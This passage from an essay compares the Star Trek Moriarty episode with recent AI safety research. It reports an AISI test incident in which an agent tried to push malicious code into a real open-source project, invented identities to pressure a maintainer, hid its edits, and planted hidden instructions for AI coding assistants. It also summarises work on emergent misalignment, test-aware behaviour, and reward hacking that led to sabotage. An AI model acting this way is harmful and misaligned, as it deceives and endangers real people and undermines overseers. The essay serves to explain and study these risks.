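That last excuse is harder to make for an incident in July 2026, which involved real people. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits in nine of its 43 runs.

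In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting over under another name. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

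A maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. AISI noticed the incident on July 28 because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but nobody told it to leave people alone or to avoid using the internet for this either. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. La Forge also relied on a limit he hadn't stated. Another AISI mistake, an error in the prompt, led the agent in a number of runs to believe that the puzzle had no solution within the rules. That error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even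 when it had the instructions it needed to solve the puzzle properly.

The comparison with Moriarty is weaker on access. He gains control of a system that should have been closed to him, whereas AISI's agents used a connection AISI had given them. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

Contests have also reached the outside world by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave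 a model little opportunity to cause one.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It said the real world it was dealing with was simulated, whereas Moriarty is a simulated man who finds out that there is a real world.

If the model had made an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model can read only so much text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real.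 They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The order was much more effective than the facts that made it necessary. This suggests that a capable system may not apply unstated limits even when it understands the situation. However, operators normally put such orders in the main instructions, where a model might take them more seriously than in a summary.

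Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers use AI assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

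Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also judged the conduct severe. In a separate study of another Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had found the same bias toward calling targets simulated. Drawing on that study, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would probably have accepted the excuse and raised no alarm.

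### How newer models behave

To see whether this happened in only one run, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated contests. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons models gave for not trying.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
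| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. OpenAI's three models do get worse as they get more capable. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 do much better, which at first sight suggests that the company fixed the problem.

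The newer Anthropic models' better scores may reflect a real improvement, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested could get the same scores, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

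The rates also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The decline agrees with AISI's result, but 30% is far higher than AISI's 0.3%. It seems safe to conclude only that newer models do this less often in the situations people have tested.

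### Asking for one trait and getting a character

La Forge asked for an opponent able to defeat Data, but Moriarty also had manners, ambition and eventually a wish to go on living. Similarly, a language model trained on a narrow task can develop unwanted behavior outside that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that has security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contain nothing about people, power or morality. When the researchers asked the retrained model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o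 never did.

A further experiment helps to explain why. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, the difference came from what it implied about the person writing it. An assistant who secretly sabotages a customer's program is a nastier character than one who helps a teacher, and the model seems to have learned the character along with the code. Still, even the misaligned copy gave mostly ordinary answers, and the effect was much weaker in some other models.

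Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a very small model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined the internal activity of the retrained models and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage.

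The follow-up closest to La Forge's situation is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They showed a model documents describing how to cheat the automatic tests on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where it could do so. Once it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive elsewhere, and when asked to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The new wording had changed what kind of character the cheating implied. La Forge asked for an "adversary", which in a Holmes story suggests a criminal. A request for a friendly rival of equal skill might have produced a character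 who was just as clever but much less likely to kidnap Pulaski.

In all these experiments, though, training changed the model. A single request can make a model play a villain, but only for that conversation. Betley and colleagues needed thousands of training examples, and their model stayed changed for everyone who used it.

### Drawing out an ability and creating one

The main difference between the holodeck and today's chatbots is that a prompt draws on what a language model can already do, rather than giving it new abilities as training does. AISI relies on the same idea when it writes in its report that it disables filters to "elicit a model's underlying capabilities". Mythos 5 could write malicious code and impersonate a programmer before anyone set it a puzzle. If the crew are right about Moriarty, by contrast, no mind like his existed on the ship until La Forge asked for one.

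The difference matters for safety because people can test a model for an existing ability before releasing it and restrict the model if they find one, whereas La Forge had nothing to test. Such testing is far from perfect, and AISI admits that the conduct in July went further than it expected. The difference is also smaller if Sotala is right about starship computers, because La Forge would then have drawn out an intelligence that was already there.

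Asking an AI to build or train another AI is much closer to the story. Suppose someone asks an agent for a model that can beat a particular rival at negotiation. The agent might collect examples of successful negotiators, many of whom bluff and threaten, and train a new model on them. The user would get the ability they asked for, but the emergent misalignment results suggest that the new model could also have a character that neither the user nor the agent chose or wanted.

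The amount of AI development that AI can do alone is changing quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the model's ability to do AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. It also says that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that Anthropic's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. People at Anthropic therefore still make many of the decisions involved in turning a request for a better model into a finished one, and any of them could ask what else the model will be able to do.

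But the events of the parable require much less ability from an AI than replacing a leading laboratory's staff would. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's character by training it on 6,000 short examples through a service that OpenAI sold to the public. An agent that can write the examples and pay for the service could do the same in response to one spoken request, and the person who made the request might never see the examples.
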